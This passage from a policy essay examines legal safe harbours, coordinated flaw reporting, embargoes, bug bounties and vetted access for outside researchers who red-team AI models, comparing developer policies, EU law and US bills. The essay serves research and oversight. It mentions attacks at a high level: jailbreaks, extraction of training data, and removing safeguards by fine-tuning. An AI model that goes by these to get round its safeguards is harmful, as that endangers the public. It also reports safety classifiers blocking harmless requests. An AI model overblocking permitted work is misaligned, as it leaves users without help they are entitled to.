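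### Why the protection goes beyond security

Longpre and colleagues start from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and extend it to any unwanted behaviour that the developer's usage policy normally forbids. They do so because researchers cannot study such behaviour without asking for it. For example, to find out whether a chatbot gives teenagers instructions for self-harm, a researcher has to request those instructions, which the policy forbids.

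A usage policy mostly lists what customers may not do, so it does not cover everything that can go wrong. For example, a chatbot that gives biased advice about renting a flat may not breach it. The model commitments therefore cover research into the system's behaviour in general, including whatever the policy disallows.

The researchers say the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the developer should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was done in good faith. A developer with that power could read the results before deciding whether the work qualified. Safety researchers would have most to fear when their findings were most damaging, and could not rely on the promise of protection when planning a study. Under the proposal, a developer could still sue someone who broke its rules, but it would have to convince a judge.

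But the developer would still write the rules and choose which systems they covered. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could exclude its most popular product without breaking any promise.

### What the 2025 proposal added

Common rules would make that harder. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard rules of engagement for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws. It also asks developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, one of the paper's 34 authors, says it also urges governments to favour systems open to outside evaluation when they buy AI. That would give developers a commercial reason to sign up.

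The largest addition was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company and agency it concerned. AI flaws often transfer from one system to another, so a prompt that defeats one chatbot may defeat several. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes how people now commonly either email the developer, only for the report to disappear, or post the flaw on social media. Other affected developers may never hear about a flaw reported only by email, and posting it publicly may alert attackers at the same time as developers.

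Part of this system now exists as a demonstration. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, then built an open-source tool that prepares one report for many recipients. Nine of the existing systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

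### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose the lab finds that ChatGPT usually refuses to discuss overdoses with a self-described teenager but answers when the question is presented as homework. This happens in 38 of 1,000 conversations, and the same wording works on two other companies' chatbots.

The team starts by recording what the developers will need to reproduce the problem: the prompts, the version of each model, the time, and whether it used the app or the API. It also reports the failure rate, as *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) recommends for flaws in a model's output. Without that figure, a developer who tried the prompt ten times and got ten refusals might close the case.

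The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool refers the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the material even as evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the team fills in six required fields, or up to 30 for more detail. It then selects the three developers as recipients, along with a coordinator such as CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. The demonstration version delivers reports to only a few organisations, so for now the lab would have to send some copies itself.

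The embargo runs from the date of the report. Under the 2024 commitments, the team keeps the details confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days, while the developers reproduce the flaw and work on a fix. If a developer needs longer, the coordination centre would help settle the request under the 2025 proposal. Otherwise the lab can publish on day 90, even if a developer has done nothing.

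The deadline matters because some developers do not respond. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, told SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). If publication required the developer's consent, a developer could keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

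An embargo can work well when the developer cooperates. In late 2023 researchers found that GPT-3.5, when asked to repeat certain words a thousand times, began to produce fragments of personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before revealing it, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reprint of a Wired report.

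Some findings are still too dangerous to publish in full after 90 days, such as a prompt that gets weapons instructions from a model nobody has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could still describe the work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay, and tell governments and other affected developers before then. The lab's paper might name the models, describe the general weakness and report how long each company took to respond, but leave out the text an attacker would copy. The 2024 commitments also require researchers to withhold indefinitely any details that would be illegal to release.

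For other findings, 90 days may be too long. Keeping a working jailbreak secret protects the public from people who would use it. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who ask ordinary questions, secrecy mainly delays a warning to their parents. It would make more sense to base the delay on how much publication would help someone exploit the flaw.

Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer took up the reporting part of these proposals in June, when they introduced the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). Ross's substitute text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology support voluntary reporting, set up a national database and help develop norms for when to publish. Its definition of a flaw includes safety problems that involve no attacker and no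 actual harm. But the text doesn't protect researchers from liability, so a researcher who reported a jailbreak could be documenting their own breach of contract.

### Whether later review helps attackers

Longpre and colleagues argue, following Abdo's group, that this kind of safe harbour would not enable more malicious use than already happens. A court would examine the person's conduct afterwards. Anyone who had used a jailbreak to plan an attack would get no protection because they had broken the rules, and anything already illegal would remain illegal.

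This argument is largely convincing for lawsuits. A contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. It would also be hard to pose as a researcher afterwards without a dated report to the developer and a record of having kept the embargo. The rule might still help a few people in borderline cases. A developer might hesitate to sue a user who could plausibly claim to be a researcher, and someone who found a jailbreak could put off deciding whether to report it or sell it.

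The argument is much weaker for account suspensions. If a user keeps asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the developer must quickly decide whether to cut them off. If a reviewer concludes a month later that the user was not a researcher, the developer cannot take back the answers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious users cheaply, and that developers may need to review some exemptions in advance. Their registration scheme reduces the risk because the developer could still suspend unregistered accounts. The Knight Institute's bill would let platforms use technical barriers, but it would also protect qualifying researchers who got past them.

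Klyman and colleagues overstate the case when they write that safety testing brings no additional risks because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak AI models, which supports the point that attackers look for flaws without permission. But it also means that a protected account or a carelessly published prompt could help people who would use it to kill. The 2024 paper is more cautious than the later memo and recommends more empirical study of the trade-off.

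### Vague rules, anonymous testers and the cost of a trial

A university's lawyers might reasonably object that "good faith" and "reasonable measures" are too vague to rely on. The Knight Institute would have the Federal Trade Commission define the bill's main terms within 180 days, after public comment, and update them as platforms change. No regulator would clarify a company's voluntary promise, and Longpre and colleagues accept that the meaning of good faith may need to change as AI creates new risks. Still, a court could easily check many of the duties, such as whether the lab reported the flaw, waited 90 days and deleted a stranger's data. It would have more trouble deciding whether thousands of test prompts had harmed other people's experience of the service.

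A developer may be unable to trace an anonymous user who abuses the protection. But anyone who wants to use the safe harbour in court has to come forward and explain what they did, so it gives no defence to someone who stays anonymous.

Proposals differ on whether people should be able to report flaws anonymously. Longpre and Appel want developers to allow it, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak. Anonymity is useful while researchers have reason to fear retaliation, and a tester could keep records to prove authorship in a later dispute. Identity checks seem more important for people seeking dangerous material than for those submitting it.

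The cost of a trial is the hardest objection to answer. Under the Institute's bill, a researcher sued by a platform must show the court that the project met the conditions. Yet according to the same white paper, few researchers can afford to risk litigation.

The AI proposals are meant to prevent lawsuits from starting. In the 2024 version, the developer promises not to threaten or sue researchers who comply. Longpre and Appel describe a 2025 version in which the developer commits to taking no legal action unless it has evidence that the researcher broke the rules. That is better for researchers than having to prove their compliance, but a developer that misreads the evidence or ignores its promise can still take them to court. Neither the Institute's bill nor the 2024 commitments would require a developer that sued and lost to pay the researcher's legal costs. Adding that requirement would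 discourage weak lawsuits and make the protection more useful to people without the support of a university or newspaper.

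## Leaving permission to the developer

A researcher who gets the developer's permission beforehand is unlikely to end up in court over the testing. Developers can give permission now, without new legislation, and their policies mostly let them decide who receives it.

### Why the developer might be the right judge

A developer knows its own system better than an outsider can. Its staff know which filters screen a question before the model answers, which weaknesses earlier testers found and which kinds of answer could do serious damage. They can also stop misuse while it is happening, which a later court ruling cannot do.

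A developer can also set different limits for different hazards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced classifiers (programs that screen requests) for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If a classifier detects one of these subjects, a weaker model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user, according to the post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

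Companies can correct their mistakes faster than lawmakers can. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by early August Anthropic had cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company still barred virology, toxicology and other work that could serve either medical or harmful purposes. By comparison, the copyright exemption for security researchers comes up for review every three years.

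The case for developers vetting researchers is most persuasive where a mistake is irreversible, as when a model gives someone a weapons recipe. A developer has much less reason to vet a lab that studies how ChatGPT answers distressed teenagers, because bad answers mainly endanger the teenagers who are already getting them.

### How a company's promise works in law

A company's permission can remove part of the case against a researcher, because it makes access to the company's computers authorised under the CFAA. It can also serve as the owner's authorisation, which the copyright exceptions for security testing require.

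Contract terms need a separate waiver, because a user can have permission to access a system and still break the rules for using it. The waiver covers only the research, so the researcher still has to pay the bill and may not use the output to train a rival model.

Last, the company promises not to sue, which covers its remaining claims. If it sues anyway, the researcher can use the promise as a defence. US courts can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing in return, so a careful researcher would keep a dated copy of the policy.

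The code-hosting company GitHub, which Microsoft owns, goes a little further in its bug bounty. It promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub shares details from the report only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher.

### HackerOne's standard promise

Most of these elements appear in the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced on 20 January as a standard text for companies that use its platform. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company exempts the research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis" and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else brings a case, the company will say on request that the research was in good faith.

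The definition covers good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction of "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users.

HackerOne adapted this wording from the Justice Department's and fixed the main problem with the original by using the term "unintended outcome", which can include biased or dangerous advice as well as security flaws. It also dropped the word "solely", which should reassure researchers who hope to publish or win a bounty.

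HackerOne's new definition is narrower than the Justice Department's in one respect. The Justice Department accepts research that benefits a whole class of devices or services, while HackerOne mentions only the system under test and the people who use it. AI also harms many people who never use it, such as a tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software or a woman whose face appears in a fake nude image. Adding "or the public" would have made clear that the definition covers research on these harms, though a generous reader would say it already does because such research makes the system safer.

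HackerOne lists conduct that may not qualify:

- withholding findings until somebody pays
- damaging systems unnecessarily or extracting sensitive data
- reverse engineering, training on or otherwise duplicating a system to create a competing product

The last example is a sensible way to handle competitors. A rival company could test a chatbot for dangerous advice, but it would risk losing protection if it used the answers to build a substitute.

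Researchers should ask the company first about anything that might not qualify, and they must report their work while the company's programme is active. A lab that spends three months on a study could fail to meet the second requirement if the programme closes before it reports. HackerOne's guidance to companies is more generous to researchers. It says that protection should apply by default whenever research meets the definition, and that a company may not remove it retroactively.

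The guidance also bars a company from deciding alone whether research was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. HackerOne names no arbitrator, so an unresolved disagreement could still end up in court. The statement also includes no promise to keep a researcher's account open or let them publish.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI promise, whereas its older promise to security researchers is on by default in new programmes. Opting in doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge and leave its main chatbot out of the programme.

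HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, though it listed Anthropic among its customers. In the public record of Anthropic's bug bounty from 7 May 2026, the fields for the AI safe harbour and the older security promise are both empty. The security promise was switched on in the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed the same day. The empty fields may be only a gap in the record, since the policies of both programmes include Anthropic's own promise not to sue.

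### What the developers offer now

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each publish some rules for outsiders who find flaws. xAI's usage policy now uses the name SpaceXSI, while its security guidelines from early 2026 still used xAI. The table compares the three companies' rules with HackerOne's text.

| | HackerOne's text | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Covered | Outside the bounty; reports go by email | Some kinds of abuse covered, jailbreaks excluded | Outside the bounty; reports go by email |
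| Who decides what is allowed | Both sides, using common standards | Anthropic alone | OpenAI, case by case | xAI, through written consent or a place on its red team |
| Publication | No rule | Only after written confirmation | Security findings need OpenAI's release, under its 2023 rules | No rule in its security guidelines |
| Researchers' accounts | No promise | No promise | Circumventing safeguards may cost a user access | No promise |

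Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks but does not clearly protect them when they do. Its promise not to sue covers research that follows its bounty policy, which excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic would probably not sue a university that sent it a jailbreak, but the university's lawyers would struggle to find a written commitment that rules out a lawsuit.

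Even if Anthropic extended the same conditions to safety research, they would fit it badly. Testers must act solely to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic. They may not keep any data they collect, which creates the same problem for a lab's transcripts as Portugal's deletion rule. Anthropic generally presumes good faith if people follow the rules, but it reserves the "final and sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024.

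Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. When OpenAI launched its security bounty, it required testers to keep flaws confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Under the 2024 safe harbour proposal, a lab could publish at the end of the embargo whether or not the developer had replied.

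OpenAI tells people who want to look for security flaws to follow a policy that explains how to "request authorization for testing". Its disclosure policy contains no promise not to sue and refers researchers to the bounty programme for detailed rules. SecurityWeek reports that the newer safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

The safety bounty's scope is odd for a safety researcher. OpenAI will consider paying someone who discovers how to evade an account ban, but not someone who gets the model to use rude language. It may also reward other flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. The lab that found dangerous overdose advice could show the harm but would have more trouble suggesting a discrete fix, because reducing a failure rate may mean retraining the model.

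Google and Meta had similar gaps in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google accepted prompt attacks and the extraction of training data but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta accepted only privacy and security issues. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* do describe an "abuse risk" as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way, even without a security hole. This idea is useful because it fits many chatbot failures well, and Google recognises that the answer is often to add protections and keep the feature.

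xAI offers the least. Its guidelines tell bounty hunters that they take part at their own risk, cap the company's liability to them at $200 and contain no promise not to sue. The usage policy forbids people to circumvent safeguards without "official written consent" or a place on an official red team. An earlier version from xAI asked for the company's "official blessing", so a researcher at least now knows what proof to get. A superseded version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses even prohibited tools that "benchmark" its services, which on a plain reading rules out ordinary evaluation.

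### When permission runs out

Anthropic can change its policies at any time by posting new ones. The old policy still covers flaws people have already reported, but not studies still under way. This is a practical worry, since OpenAI's usage policy had an exception for research in 2024 but not in October 2025. HackerOne makes withdrawal slightly harder, because a company that has adopted its AI promise must ask HackerOne's staff to switch it off. Developers could better protect researchers by honouring the old terms for any study that began before the change.

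A government can also overrule the developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

Three days after the order, about 100 prominent cybersecurity professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They wanted the models for protecting networks, and their complaint was not about Anthropic's safeguards. But an outside lab evaluating Fable would also have lost access, whatever Anthropic had promised it.

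A promise also binds only the company that makes it, as HackerOne's statement makes explicit. This is a bigger problem when researchers test AI agents. If the lab tests an agent that books appointments on a clinic's website, OpenAI cannot give permission on the clinic's behalf. For tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, OpenAI's safety bounty requires testers to obey the terms of any other company involved. GitHub's practice of getting a commitment from other companies before sharing a report would help, but those companies can refuse or discover the testing themselves.

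### Testers whom the developer chooses

Developers let some outsiders try to break their models. Johnson reports that OpenAI vets applicants to its red-teaming network, commissions the work and can choose which members do it. Some members spend as little as five to ten hours a year on it. This is a reasonable way to get expert help, but the research is not independent because OpenAI directs it.

OpenAI also runs a private programme for biology. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round into an ongoing programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their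 name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

It is right to keep secret a prompt that defeats the safeguards, but harder to justify keeping the test results secret. If eight out of ten teams defeated the safeguards within a week, they could safely tell the public so without revealing how they did it. The 2025 terms would have prohibited that disclosure.

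Longpre and colleagues describe some access programmes as unresponsive, which leaves researchers outside them to wait or break the rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker presenting the proposal said that less well-connected researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. Invited testers may feel a similar pressure, since anyone who wants a job or another invitation has a reason to be lenient with the company.

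The choice of testers matters even more when a developer can secretly change how a model behaves for everyone else. Fable had a further safeguard, against requests related to developing frontier AI models. Anthropic described it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, but left it out of the launch post and did not tell users when it applied. An outside lab measuring Fable's skill at AI research could have mistaken the safeguard's effects for a lack of ability. After open-source researchers and safety experts objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

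The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that Anthropic should have set up a programme to give outside researchers, including academics and nonprofit staff, access without the safeguards. He treated the company's wish to control frontier AI as a matter of knowing its customers. The developer would check who a person is and what they work on, then lift the safeguards for that account alone.

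Identity checks suit biology and hacking functions because they let the developer trace misuse to a named person. They would be excessive for a study of bias or self-harm advice, which uses the publicly available product. Even for the dangerous functions, an outside body could decide which applicants get access instead of the developer, who would keep the power to suspend an account in an emergency.

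## Giving vetted researchers access and protection

The main argument for approving researchers before they start, at least when their tests need access that would be disastrous if misused, is that some harm can't be undone afterwards. If a copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is stolen, anyone who holds it can remove the safeguards and run the model indefinitely, and a court can't retrieve it. Jailbreaking a chatbot is different, because a court can still decide months later whether the person acted in good faith.

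But refusing everyone would force outsiders to take the developer's word for anything they cannot see in the finished product. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had this problem with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, METR had less time than with earlier models and too little access to data and to the model's internal reasoning. METR wrote that these limits "prevent us from making robust capability assessments". METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a public body with the legal power to order access could insist on more.

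Advance approval also lets researchers know whether they are protected. If protection depends only on conduct, a team can't be certain it qualified until after a dispute. An approval letter gives lawyers and insurers at the team's university something to rely on before testing begins.

### What each level of access can show

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can answer important questions, such as how often ChatGPT gives overdose advice to a self-described fifteen-year-old. But this method is poor at measuring rare failures. If 1,000 conversations produce no dangerous answer, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar conversations could therefore still produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

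The next level of access adds internal scores and fine-tuning. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. A tester who can read these scores can multiply the probabilities of the successive pieces of a dangerous reply to get the chance that the model will write exactly that reply, even if it is one in a million. The chance that the model will give the same advice in some form is higher, because the advice can be worded in many ways, but the lab now has an estimate for a failure that nobody has yet seen. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers often need the model as it was before safety training, to compare with the released version.

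Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, lets a tester check whether a customer could remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

A researcher with the weights and training records can find out whether a model passed a safety test only because the test was in its training data. They can search the records for the test's questions and watch the model's internal activity as it answers them. Even this access may not be enough without other information. An expert report for California's governor warned that outside evaluators may be unable to test for risks effectively even with an API or the weights.

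The risks rise with each level of access. Output access gives a tester only what a paying customer already has. A fine-tuned model can be dangerous, but it stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so a researcher who needs them should probably work inside a secure facility and take away only the results.

### Europe's definition of a vetted researcher

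The fullest working definition of a vetted researcher comes from online platform regulation. Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) gives approved researchers access to internal data held by very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must either help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children's wellbeing, or help them judge how well a company is reducing those risks.

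Suppose the university lab wants to know what a designated video platform recommends to teenagers who search for help with suicidal thoughts. Its members must belong to a research organisation, which can be a university or another body whose main goal is research. The organisation must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. A company that controls the organisation must not get privileged access to the results. Under the Act's preamble, civil society groups can qualify if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. The lab easily meets these conditions, but a freelance journalist does not.

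The researchers must also be independent from commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. An employee of a rival platform would not qualify. The Act leaves the regulator to judge harder cases, such as a professor who advises a rival one day a month. A grant from a technology company does not automatically disqualify a researcher, but disclosing it gives the regulator a reason to ask what the company gets in return.

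Next, the team must show that it can keep the data secure and confidential, and describe the measures it has taken. It must also show that the data and the period it requests are necessary and proportionate. The lab could justify requesting a sample of the recommendations shown to teenage accounts over six months, but not those teenagers' private messages. Belgian and Portuguese hacking law has a similar proportionality rule, but here the researcher must satisfy it before the work begins.

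Finally, the researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time and to protecting users' personal data. They do not need the company's consent, unlike testers in OpenAI's biology bounty.

Approval covers one research project, so a professor approved to study recommendations to teenagers has to apply again to study election adverts. This limits what a careless or dishonest researcher could do with approval.

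### Who decides, and what has happened so far

The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, makes the decision. For most large American platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment, but the coordinator in the company's country makes the final decision.

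A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator then decides. The regulator can withdraw access from a researcher who stops meeting the conditions, after hearing their side.

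These rules could not work fully without a delegated act, a regulation that fills in the details of a law. The Commission adopted one in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October. Researchers now apply through a single online portal, and the coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. Companies must publish an overview of the data they hold so that researchers know which datasets exist. The coordinator decides how the researcher will get the data and can require that sensitive material stay in a secure environment.

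The first decisions under this procedure were due around late February 2026, so researchers have had little time to finish studies. There is more experience with a separate part of Article 40, which requires companies to give researchers access to data that is already public on their services. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The breach included a ban in X's terms of service on eligible researchers collecting that data independently.

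Under the DSA, a company can break the law by imposing the kind of term that American testers have to fear. But Article 40 does not give researchers general immunity from lawsuits. It protects them mainly by giving them a right to the data, which makes it hard for the company to argue that they weren't entitled to collect it.

### Which AI services Article 40 reaches

Article 40 already covers some AI features because they are part of designated services. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing are designated search engines, and in 2024 the Commission questioned both companies about risks from generative AI in their services. X is a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into its use of the chatbot Grok.

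At the start of 2026 the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot, though it was still assessing ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But a service takes on the duties only after the Commission designates it, usually four months later. A lab planning a study should check the Commission's current list.

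Even a designation would solve only part of the lab's problem. Article 40 gives researchers access to data that a company holds, such as records of how often a chatbot shows a crisis helpline. Such data could reveal what happens to real teenagers, which invented prompts cannot. But Article 40 does not clearly entitle anyone to jailbreak the model, fine-tune it or keep an account open while they try.

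### What the EU's AI rules add

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives access to models mainly to the authorities. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts for this and demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

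This gives a few people strong access. Appointed experts work on questions the Commission has chosen, and the Act gives university labs no way to apply with their own questions.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

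Developers that sign the chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model as part of their risk assessment. The evaluators must have secure systems, expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and they must agree to protect confidential information. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable in a small field, but it gives developers a reason to define "qualified" narrowly.

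Once a model is on the market, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. This last version shows what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators.

The Code also bars a developer from retaliating against these evaluators, whether through the courts or by technical means such as closing their accounts, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not:

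- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- threaten anyone with their findings
- ignore the developer's disclosure procedure

That procedure must not let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. That is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90-day embargo in the 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues.

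On paper, this is close to the combination of legal and technical safe harbours that American researchers have been requesting since 2024. But the developer still picks the evaluators, and what counts as an "adequate" number of them is open to interpretation. The non-retaliation promise covers only those evaluators. The lab studying overdose advice could apply, but a developer could easily justify choosing someone else, because overdose advice is not among the risks that the chapter always requires developers to assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

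### The American bills

US lawmakers have focused on checking the largest developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal bills on 4 December. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, but none of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who would pay | What they could examine | Protection from liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, if they are its employees | Models before the company uses or releases them | Federal employees already have broad personal protection for official acts |
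| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Not reported | Models that need approval before release | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | The developer hires the organisation | Unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The developer may pay | The developer and its models, periodically | None reported |

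Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, released the draft text on 2 December. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, the government would provide that outside scrutiny. This avoids the awkwardness of a company paying its own examiner, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

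Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Three months before introducing it, Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill relies on independent verification organisations rather than direct government testing.

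The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how licensing might work. An organisation applying for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, report its funding sources and revenue, and check its leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. It would also submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up as models change. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether to grant the licence, with advice from expert panels.

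Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one of these verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Developers that break the verification rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill but kept the verification organisations.

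Anthropic's draft has a similar but weaker structure. Registered evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court to block the model (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and change the language overriding state laws.

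The lack of liability protection leaves private evaluators open to lawsuits. A critical report could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the developer might sue over a breach of confidentiality or an alleged error. A hacking claim would be implausible, because the developer hired the evaluators and gave them access. The FRONTIER Act already forbids material misrepresentations in evaluators' reports. A matching clause could protect evaluators from liability for honest reports to the Commerce Department, even if they contain reasonable mistakes.

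None of this would help the university lab much. The evaluators in these proposals would work for the government or under contract to a developer, so their work would be official or contracted testing. The July FRONTIER text also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one teenager at a time would not meet that definition, however many teenagers were harmed.

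### Government testers or private ones

The choice between officials and licensed firms depends partly on how many labs need assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that government assessment depends on adequate staffing, because the framework it reviews lets a developer release a model if the government's testers miss their deadline.

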